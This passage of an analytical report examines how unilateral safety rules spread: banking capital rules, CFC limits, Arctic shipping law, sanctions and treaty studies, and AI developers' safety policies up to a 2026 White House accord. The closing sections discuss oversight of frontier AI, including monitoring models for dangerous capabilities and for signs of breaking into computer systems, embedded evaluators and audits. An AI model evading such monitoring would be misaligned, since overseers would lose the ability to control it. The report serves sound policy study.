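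Japan won a concession on the other half, supplementary capital. Japanese banks owned shares in other companies that they had bought long before at low prices and still recorded at those prices. The accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains as supplementary capital. The example bank could therefore meet its whole $6 million supplementary requirement without raising new money if its shares were worth about $13.3 million more than it had paid for them.

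The concession made the rule easier for Japan to accept, but it also tied the safety of Japanese banks to the stock market. Japanese share prices fell by almost half between the end of 1989 and October 1990, and much of this capital disappeared when the banks needed it. The Committee had been firmer on other points. It reported that in the final round it rejected a range of proposals on the definition of capital that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or upset the competitive balance.

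The accord was stricter for some banks, and looser for others, than the American rule it replaced as the main standard. Since 1985 American regulators had required total capital of 6% of all assets, whatever their risk. The example bank would have needed $18 million under that rule and $12 million under the accord. A bank with $300 million of company loans would have needed $18 million under the old rule and $24 million under the accord. American regulators put the accord into domestic rules in 1989, as *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* records. They also kept a separate minimum based on total assets, so a national rule remained in force alongside the joint one, as with the double-hull act.

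The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Basel Accord was less a safety measure than a way to shift costs onto Japanese banks. In their account, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who demanded tougher rules without hurting American banks, and a common standard let them do both. The accord's stated concern with competitive inequality fits this account. But the accord also had a plausible safety purpose, and both motives could have been present. A country that moves first and wants to protect its own firms can still spread a useful safety rule, although other governments will look for a hidden advantage.

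The Basel accord was never a treaty, but it gained legal force because governments wrote it into national law, as well over a hundred countries eventually did. A 2004 revision weakened the joint rule by letting large banks use their own models to estimate risk, which gave them much of the control over its interpretation and often lowered the capital they needed. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened the rule by raising the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and adding a buffer of 2.5%.

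### CFCs

American agencies issued the aerosol ban in March 1978, and it took full effect in April 1979. It did not cover refrigeration, foam or cleaning solvents, and American use of CFCs for those purposes kept growing.

In the early 1980s, both sides in the talks on CFCs proposed worldwide rules that they already followed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFC aerosols. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little because its factories had capacity to spare. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set up a framework for protecting the ozone layer but contained no limits on CFCs.

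Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American companies were also changing their position. A lawsuit threatened to force the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate CFCs further on its own, which would again have imposed the cost on American producers alone. In 1986 an industry alliance and DuPont, the largest producer, announced their support for international limits. DuPont also had the expertise to develop substitutes, which it could sell profitably only if regulation made CFCs scarce.

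Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. Developing countries with low consumption could delay compliance by ten years. The protocol would take effect once 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This was safer than the test-ban treaty's requirement that 44 listed states ratify, since no small country could hold up the rest.

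Article 4 contained the trade measures that interested Barrett. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They then had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and any party that did not object to the list had to ban those imports too. The parties also had to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. These measures penalized exceeding the limits more than refusing to sign, because a non-party that could show it was meeting the limits escaped them.

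The protocol was stronger overall than the American rule because it limited the total amount of CFCs, although it did not ban aerosols. Each country could choose where to cut. The American rule had controlled only one use, so the total could still rise.

Later meetings made the protocol much stricter. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Under Article 2, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits on substances already covered, and the change would bind every party. Adding new substances required an amendment that each state had to ratify. The London meeting also created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state has since ratified the protocol.

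Threats and payments worked together here, and nobody can fully separate their effects. The aerosol ban also did not produce the protocol by itself. The protocol came nine and a half years after the ban, and the Europeans resisted for most of that time even though the ban had shown that substitutes worked. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the change in industry's position probably mattered more.

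Scientists can check compliance by measuring banned gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen unexpectedly. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where inspectors had missed the production. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

### Arctic shipping

In 1969 the American tanker *Manhattan* sailed through the Northwest Passage, the sea route among Canada's Arctic islands, to test whether tankers could use it to carry Alaskan oil. Canada's parliament responded with the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act of 1970, which applied to ships within 100 nautical miles of Canada's Arctic coast. The act let the government set standards for hulls and equipment, keep unsuitable ships out of certain zones, and make owners pay for pollution even if they were not at fault.

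The United States protested that international law gave Canada no such authority over foreign ships on the high seas. American officials feared that other coastal states would follow Canada's example and restrict the movement of warships and trade elsewhere. Canada had expected a legal challenge, so the day before introducing the bill, it withdrew disputes about such laws from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It restored that jurisdiction only in 1985, after it had won recognition for its rule by other means.

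That recognition came in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated Article 234 largely among themselves. It gives coastal states the right to make and enforce pollution rules for ships in ice-covered areas up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The rules must not discriminate between ships, must have "due regard to navigation" and must rest on the best available scientific evidence. Article 236 exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, which met the main American concern.

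Unlike the other three successes, Article 234 obliges other countries to tolerate Canada's standards rather than adopt them, and it lets Canada's Arctic neighbours write their own. It gave Canada's rule a stronger legal basis and a wider potential reach, but added conditions that Canada had not imposed on itself. Canada later extended its act from 100 to 200 nautical miles.

Canada had leverage because it was prepared to enforce its legal claim off its own coast and because each side had something to trade in the negotiation. The United States wanted free passage for its navy around the world, and an exception for icy waters was a small concession if it kept the wider rule intact. The small number of countries involved must have helped. Canada would probably have obtained less if every shipping nation had negotiated the article line by line.

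Coastal states and shipping nations still disagree about how much Article 234 permits. When Canada made reporting compulsory for large ships in its Arctic waters in 2010, the United States objected that Canada should have sought IMO approval. Russia also relies on Article 234 to control traffic along its northern coast. This right applies only where ice covers the sea "for most of the year", so melting ice could remove the legal basis for these rules even if no one amends the article.

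Ships from all the main maritime states came under a shared minimum standard 47 years after Canada's act. The Polar Code, which IMO members made mandatory from 2017, sets safety requirements for ships in polar waters and bans the discharge of oil in the Arctic.

### Which levers carry over to AI

Market-access rules apply best to the sale of AI services. A government whose citizens and companies are valuable customers could require an outside test before a developer offers them a model, much as the United States required double hulls on tankers entering its ports. But a tanker has to enter port to deliver its oil, and an inspector can board it there, whereas a developer can train a dangerous model and use it inside the company without offering it to anyone. A market-access rule would reach such a model only if the government knew it existed and made access for the developer's other products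 depend on that model's compliance.

Visible accidents may prompt AI rules less dependably than they prompted shipping rules. People can see an oil slick and usually identify the ship, whereas experts could argue for months over how much an AI model contributed to a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. The worst accidents that AI rules are meant to prevent might also leave little opportunity to improve the rules afterwards. But governments sometimes act before the worst happens. Canada did so after a trial voyage, and the Montreal negotiators agreed on cuts before scientists had established what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

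Whether developers can offer a compliant substitute depends on what the AI rule restricts. Double-hull tankers carry the same oil as single-hull ones, and newer refrigerants cool the same food. Similarly, most customers would lose nothing if a model refused to help with biological weapons, so developers could accept that rule and keep their sales. A limit on general capability has no comparable substitute, because customers are paying for that capability.

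An existing body gives the country that regulates first a place to send its proposal and a procedure for improving the rule later. The IMO and the Basle Committee both existed before the national rules they took up. AI has no global body that can tighten a binding safety rule by majority vote or treat silence as consent. *Global Governance* (2024), for which Microsoft commissioned studies of older institutions, recommends asking which of their functions AI needs instead of which institution to copy. It also suggests that formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War than they are now. Microsoft sells AI and has a commercial interest in compatible rules across countries, but the small number of treaties covering AI is consistent with its point.

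A good procedure can't produce agreement by itself. In October 2025, the IMO committee that had adopted the double-hull rule met to adopt limits on greenhouse gases from ships, having already approved a draft. The members failed to agree and voted to adjourn for a year, according to LISCR's *MEPC 84 meeting summary*. Many governments apparently saw more at stake in a rule about the fuel of every large ship than in one about tanker hulls. AI rules could meet the same resistance if governments expect them to affect the whole economy.

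The expectation of more national regulation may matter as much as any of these levers. American banks and CFC producers had reason to support joint rules because they thought their own government would otherwise restrict them alone. AI developers who expect strict national laws would likewise have good reason to lobby for rules that also bind foreign rivals. If they expect no such laws, a joint rule would only add to their costs.

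## Statistics on treaties and experiments on leading by example

A statistical count, unlike a set of famous cases, can suggest how often a first mover gets others to follow, if the researcher knows about most of the attempts, including the failures. Experiments allow a researcher to set up the same situation with and without a first mover and compare the results.

### American attempts to spread environmental rules

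In a book published in 2000, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre examined major American regulations on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries. She asked which of them the United States had tried to get other countries to adopt, and how well it had succeeded. Her data include the times since the mid-1970s when the United States threatened or imposed trade restrictions to raise another country's environmental standards. She counted an attempt as a success only if the foreign government passed a law in line with American preferences and then enforced it.

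*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) compares 76 of these episodes with American pressure over trade barriers and labour standards, and tabulates the number of successes in each group.

| Aim of American pressure | Threat only | Sanctions imposed | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental standards | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 55 of 76 (72%) |
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 45 of 86 (52%) |
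| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 | 15 of 33 (45%) |

Threats did better than actual sanctions in all three groups, although for trade barriers the difference just misses statistical significance. Sanctions reduce trade for both sides, so a government that would rather change its law than lose the trade has reason to give in before they are imposed. The governments that end up under sanctions are mostly those that are determined to resist or don't believe the threat, so the difference doesn't mean that carrying out a threat makes it less effective. Some of DeSombre's targets changed their behaviour within days of the first restrictions, once they saw that the United States was not bluffing.

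The pattern fits the version of the two-developer game in which the first mover can impose a penalty. If the penalty is large enough and the follower believes it will be imposed, the first mover never has to impose it. The pattern also helps explain why many scholars thought sanctions rarely work. The best-known data set, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, gives a success rate of 34% for 1900 to 1990, but only five of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

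Even so, 72% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that a national safety rule will spread. The count leaves out rules that the United States never tried to spread, and Drezner acknowledges that officials may have avoided making threats they expected to fail. He adds that some governments may have complied before anyone threatened them, which would make the estimate too low. The count also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether some of the 55 governments would have changed their laws without American pressure.

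The United States also didn't choose its attempts at random. DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, studied the origins of 13 American laws that threatened or imposed import restrictions for conservation. She found that they arose from an interaction between environmentalists and industries that regulation had put at a disadvantage, much like the American CFC producers. The United States may be much less likely to threaten other countries over a safety rule that has no domestic industry behind it.

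DeSombre counts foreign laws that match American preferences as successes. For joint codification, this definition matters more than any of the points above, because a foreign government could copy an American rule without gaining any say over its wording, and the United States could later change its own version alone.

One of these rules did push the United States towards negotiation. American shrimp fishers had to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let sea turtles escape before they drown. From 1991 the United States also required evidence of turtle protection from countries that wanted to sell it shrimp. According to DeSombre's *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*, it first applied this requirement only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, but in 1995 an American court extended it to all of the about 70 states that catch shrimp. Several Asian governments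 complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 1998 a panel ruled against the United States. The WTO's appeals body later accepted a revised version, after the United States had made the requirement more flexible and seriously tried to negotiate a joint agreement.

Trade law gives the first mover an odd incentive, because only threats that fail at first can end up before the WTO. A threat that works blocks no trade, so it never breaks trade law.

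Austria tried something similar with a much smaller market than America's. It required labels on tropical timber and raised the tariff on it by 70%, intending to spend the revenue on sustainable forestry. The exporting countries complained, some threatened to boycott Austrian companies, and Austria repealed the law. This fits the idea that a first mover needs a dominant market, but Austria had also drafted the law badly. The tariff applied to all tropical timber, however it was harvested, so exporters had nothing to gain by harvesting more carefully.

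### Do demanding treaties have fewer members?

Many scholars, including Downs and his co-authors, expect more demanding treaties to attract fewer countries. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, and the totals ranged from 1 to 180.

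They thought that depth had several components, so they read each treaty and recorded separately whether it had certain features. A treaty scored 1 for obligations if it contained quantified targets, such as a percentage cut in emissions, and 0 if its goals were vague or absent. It scored 1 for monitoring if it had any monitoring provision, and likewise for enforcement, dispute settlement, assistance and a secretariat (the office that runs a treaty).

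The statistical model predicts the number of ratifications as

years open for ratification × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where each x is the treaty's score on one feature and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. For quantified targets, b is −0.356. Since exp(−0.356) is about 0.70, a treaty with targets has about 30% fewer ratifications than an otherwise similar treaty without them. The model also takes account of the treaty's subject and of whether it protects a global resource.

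| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes, but not if protocols are left out |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. Targets alone multiply expected ratifications by 0.70. Because the effects multiply, also offering assistance to all members brings the factor to 0.70 × 1.80, or about 1.26, which is 26% more ratifications than a treaty with neither feature would get. One example of assistance is the fund that the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up in 1990.

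The study found no evidence that monitoring or enforcement deters countries from joining a treaty, but its estimates are too uncertain to rule out that either one reduces ratifications by about a fifth. The estimate for monitoring has a standard error of 0.154, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 22% fewer ratifications to about 43% more. The interval for enforcement is nearly the same.

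The very large figure for assistance to developing countries may also be too high. Negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when they need developing countries to join, so some of these treaties would have drawn a large membership anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they could not fully correct for it.

They also tested whether countries prefer treaties whose main body decides by unanimity, since each member then has a veto. They found no significant preference. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a joint AI rule that a majority can tighten later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could.

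### Why the text is a poor measure of depth

A treaty scores 1 for quantified targets if it contains a number, even one that is easy to reach. The cap on CFC production capacity that the European Community proposed in the early 1980s would have scored 1, although European factories had capacity to spare. In the terms used here, the score is closer to precision than to stringency. Downs and his co-authors wanted to compare a treaty with what its members would have done without it, a comparison that can't be made from treaty texts alone.

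Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales for some of the features. They gave up because most treaties did not fit the categories, leaving some categories with few or no cases, and because the coding became much less reliable. Their simpler scoring is easier to repeat but gives very different treaties the same score. For example, a clause on self-reporting by governments would count as monitoring just as much as a clause on inspections.

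They also concede that most monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be "little more than nominal". If so, their finding is compatible with the theory it was supposed to test. Countries may not mind enforcement clauses because they know they won't be punished, and might well stay away from a treaty with real penalties.

Counting ratifications has a similar weakness as a measure of coverage. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had 109 ratifications in the data, but its emission targets applied only to a listed group of countries, and many countries ratified it without accepting a target. The count also gives a major polluter the same weight as a country with hardly any industry. An AI treaty could score well with a hundred members even if none of them had a frontier developer.

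The largest problem is that dilution usually happens while governments are negotiating the text, and this study begins after they have finished. If negotiators had already removed whatever the most reluctant countries objected to, even a strong effect of depth on participation would be hard to see in the ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues reply that all treaties would then have similar numbers of members, when the numbers actually vary a great deal. I find this defence of the method only partly convincing, because a treaty about a few migratory species may interest few countries however little it requires of them.

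They accept that they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries from joining, and that there may well be a trade-off between depth and membership at the bargaining stage.

The model's predictions for individual treaties are also imprecise. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for MARPOL, which had 26 in the data. Its prediction for the Montreal Protocol is much closer, at 145 ratifications compared with an actual 164.

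### Games in which one player goes first

Economists study leadership with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have 10 units each, and every unit in the pot pays 0.4 units to each of them. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 16. But a player who contributes one unit gets only 0.4 of it back, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

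In the next version of the game, one player, the leader, contributes first, in view of the others. If the leader puts in 10 and nobody follows, the leader ends up with 4 and the others with 14 each. If the other three each put in 5 in response, the leader ends up with 10, the same as if nobody had contributed, and each follower ends up with 15. In this game, the leader therefore gains only if the followers give, on average, more than half of what the leader gave.

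Güth and co-authors (2007) found in experiments that groups contributed more when one member contributed first. This conflicts with the simplest models, in which a good example has no effect on a selfish rival. In such experiments, followers typically give more when the leader gives more, but still less than the leader does. Many people seem willing to cooperate if others do, but also to take some advantage of whoever goes first.

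Leadership worked better still when the leader could exclude other members from the group, because a player can lose more from being excluded than they gain by giving nothing. In the invented game, a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything gets 22 instead of 16, a gain of 6. If the leader then excludes that player for two rounds, the player keeps only 10 in each round instead of 16, a total loss of 12. A market-access rule works in much the same way, and the experimental results on exclusion are consistent with both the models and DeSombre's data.

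Güth and his co-authors also let some groups decide whether to have a leader. Most failed to appoint one, even though groups with leaders did better. An experiment that assigns a leader therefore leaves out part of the problem, which is finding a developer or government willing to go first.

### Voters and unilateral climate policy

A government may abandon a unilateral rule because its own voters object to carrying the burden alone. Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and other countries on whether climate policy should depend on what other countries do. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if others cut theirs. Respondents were more supportive of imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries or criticizing them publicly, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

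If voters generally think this way, a first mover may have more time than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because a rival's refusal would not immediately turn the public against the rule. The conditional commitment looks less promising, because it relies on a threat to drop the rule if the rival does. Voters who want the rule anyway may not want their government to carry out that threat. They would rather punish the rival in some other way, so the problem is again who has the leverage to do that.

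Other research found a larger role for what other countries do. In a conjoint experiment by Bechtel and Scheve (2013), respondents chose between climate agreements whose features varied at random. Support for an agreement rose when more countries took part and fell when it cost households more. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because someone can prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one and still want their country to act if there is no agreement at all.

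It is hard to know how far this applies to AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays for a benefit that others share, but it doesn't usually give a rival a military advantage, as it might if it stopped training its most capable AI models. General support for AI safety rules is therefore weak evidence of what people would accept if a rival kept training such models. A good survey would tell some respondents that the rival follows the rule and others that it doesn't, and would describe the possible consequences of falling behind.

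### Students and respondents as stand-ins

Laboratory experiments often use students, who play for small sums and answer to nobody. A company's directors answer to investors and can lose their jobs if a competitor takes their customers. Directors may want to return a favour as much as a student does, but they have less freedom to do it. Governments decide through ministries and security agencies whose job is partly to distrust rivals.

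Contributions are also fairly easy to check in the games, because every player knows what a contribution is worth and can see how much the leader has put in. An AI developer may not know how much a rival's safety testing costs or whether the tests were any good. Developers might therefore not match a safety promise they can't verify, even if players in the games match the leader's contribution.

The main weakness of surveys is that respondents face no consequences for their answers. People who support a unilateral rule in a questionnaire may change their minds after job losses or a campaign by the companies it restricts. Even firm public support matters only if politicians expect to win or lose votes over it, and few elections are decided by a single technical rule. Surveys are more useful for finding out whether a government could keep such a rule without an immediate public backlash than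 for predicting whether it will.

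## AI developers' own safety rules

AI developers provide more direct evidence than students or survey respondents because several of them have copied a rival's safety rule and then operated under it. Anthropic published its own safety rule in September 2023. Other companies wrote similar ones, and sixteen companies agreed to a joint version in Seoul in May 2024. Each of the three leading developers has since made its own promises easier to relax.

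### The original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and listed the safeguards for each level. The models of 2023 were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

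Anthropic wanted others to adopt its safety rule. Anthropic (2026) describes the plan as a "race to the top", in which rivals would publish similar policies and these would become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. If a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require them.

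The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied level 3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by certain well-placed employees.

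### From one company to sixteen

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. It would not develop a model further if the score stayed at critical. Google DeepMind made a softer promise in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. If a model reached a risk threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold or take other precautions.

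Anthropic counts both frameworks as successes of its own policy. It may be right, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so some would probably have written one anyway.

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also committed, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

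| Text | Duty to stop | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until the safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release above medium risk, no further development at critical | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI, whose board can overrule its managers |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put the model on hold or take other precautions | Google DeepMind | Mainly Google DeepMind |
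| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No development or release if the risk stays above the threshold | Each company, with some outside input | Each company |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional duty | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases |

The duty to stop survived almost intact in the joint Seoul text, although Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would predict something weaker. This is probably because each company chose its own thresholds. Companies were asked to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but a reluctant company could still sign and pick a threshold that its models would not reach for years. Outside checking was also optional, since companies only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part.

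Governments did little to strengthen the voluntary commitments at the Paris summit. In their joint statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, they "commend" the earlier summits but merely "note the voluntary commitments launched there". By the end of 2025, only twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework.

The leading developers made their own safety rules depend partly on their rivals' behavior. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards would be much less effective unless the whole field adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic had added a similar clause in October 2024,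 so all three companies now had one. These clauses let a company loosen its rules in response to a less careful competitor, but none requires it to match a stricter one.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now argues that total risk depends on many developers, and that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research.

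Anthropic also admits that its thresholds did not work as expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. The company added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

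Money and politics also played a part. The level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but one company might be unable to implement those for higher levels alone. The think tank RAND ranks the security of AI models from 1 to 5, with level 5 meant to stop the most determined operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers level 5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic found governments more interested in competitiveness than in regulating AI or providing such help.

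The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The plans and the recommendations differ most at the highest capability levels.

| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to show |
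|---|---|---|
| Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Keep its level 3 safeguards or better ones | Individuals and small teams don't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help for expert-backed teams with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply level 3 safeguards to more uses and alert policymakers to the most worrying routes | Even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model |
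| Automation of the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log all critical development work, try unconventional security projects and publish the findings with outside review | Not even users backed by a leading state, or the company's own chief executive, become much more able to cause a catastrophe |

For the last row, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

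Critics replied that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise. They argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that, and that making the promise conditional was a very large change.

The critics have a good case on the wording. The October 2024 exception applied only if a competitor was crossing a threshold without protection, but version 3.0 removed the promise before that had happened. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its position is easier to defend on the highest levels, where a promise to pause until it has security that no company can build alone could amount to a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic also considered keeping the promise and defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have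 found this much harder to notice than the open removal of the promise.

Gan's simulation gives some support to both sides, because a late, partial slowdown by the leader raised total risk but a full pause lowered it. Anthropic would need to know how far ahead it was and how quickly its rivals could catch up.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave up a limit on its future conduct but did not lower any safeguard already in place. The limit included RAND's security level 4, which became a recommendation for the industry. The goals in Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", although the company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

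Checking has improved at least somewhat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some cases, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out, though none of Anthropic's models required such a review in February 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Such frequent revision lets Anthropic fix mistakes quickly but gives its competitors little reason to treat the wording as settled.

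Anthropic also added conditional commitments, promising to follow the industry recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". This is close to the third version of the two-developer game and has the same weak point, because Anthropic can't be confident about safeguards it can't see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. He wrote in an essay that they would have "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

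This is the clearest case so far of one developer's unilateral promise prompting another to make the same one within days. The promise also addresses the weak point in the conditional commitments, because an evaluator who works on site might see what the company is training or using internally, which an outside tester who receives a finished model can't. But both promises leave questions open, including who picks the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

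Either company could end the arrangement by asking the evaluators to leave. OpenAI is backing a bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would remove this option by making embedded evaluators compulsory, including for competitors who made no promise. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed instead that companies test each other's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, though they may also have a motive to exaggerate them.

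Amodei's wider plan needs companies to coordinate, but competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so he asked the US government to loosen it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called this a red flag. He accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). A small developer may be less able than OpenAI to host a team of evaluators, but Gomez objected to who sets the standard and favoured an approach with more participants.

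### A planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could turn their separate policies into one standard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version of it in a July 2026 essay. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

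The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because American law requires most brokerage firms to join it and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Without a law requiring membership, an AI developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and still sell its models.

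*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan. The draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. In effect, Meta and Nvidia blocked the stricter design, much as the least enthusiastic party does in Underdal's law, even though they were outside the group and did not have to sign.

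The authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This could matter a great deal, because rivals would for the first time share control over how those promises are interpreted. The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, partly because a US government centre already does some of this work.

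Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The authority could cover them later if their models reached its thresholds. Some in the industry worry that the largest companies would decide what smaller rivals must prove, making the authority a barrier to entry.

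### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for signs that they are breaking into computer systems, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

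According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, the signatories call the accord's steps "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and say they are committed to them whether or not the law requires it. Companies must ensure that any problem found is "remediated", but the accord doesn't oblige them to stop training or hold back a model in the meantime. On this point, the accord is much weaker than the Seoul commitments.

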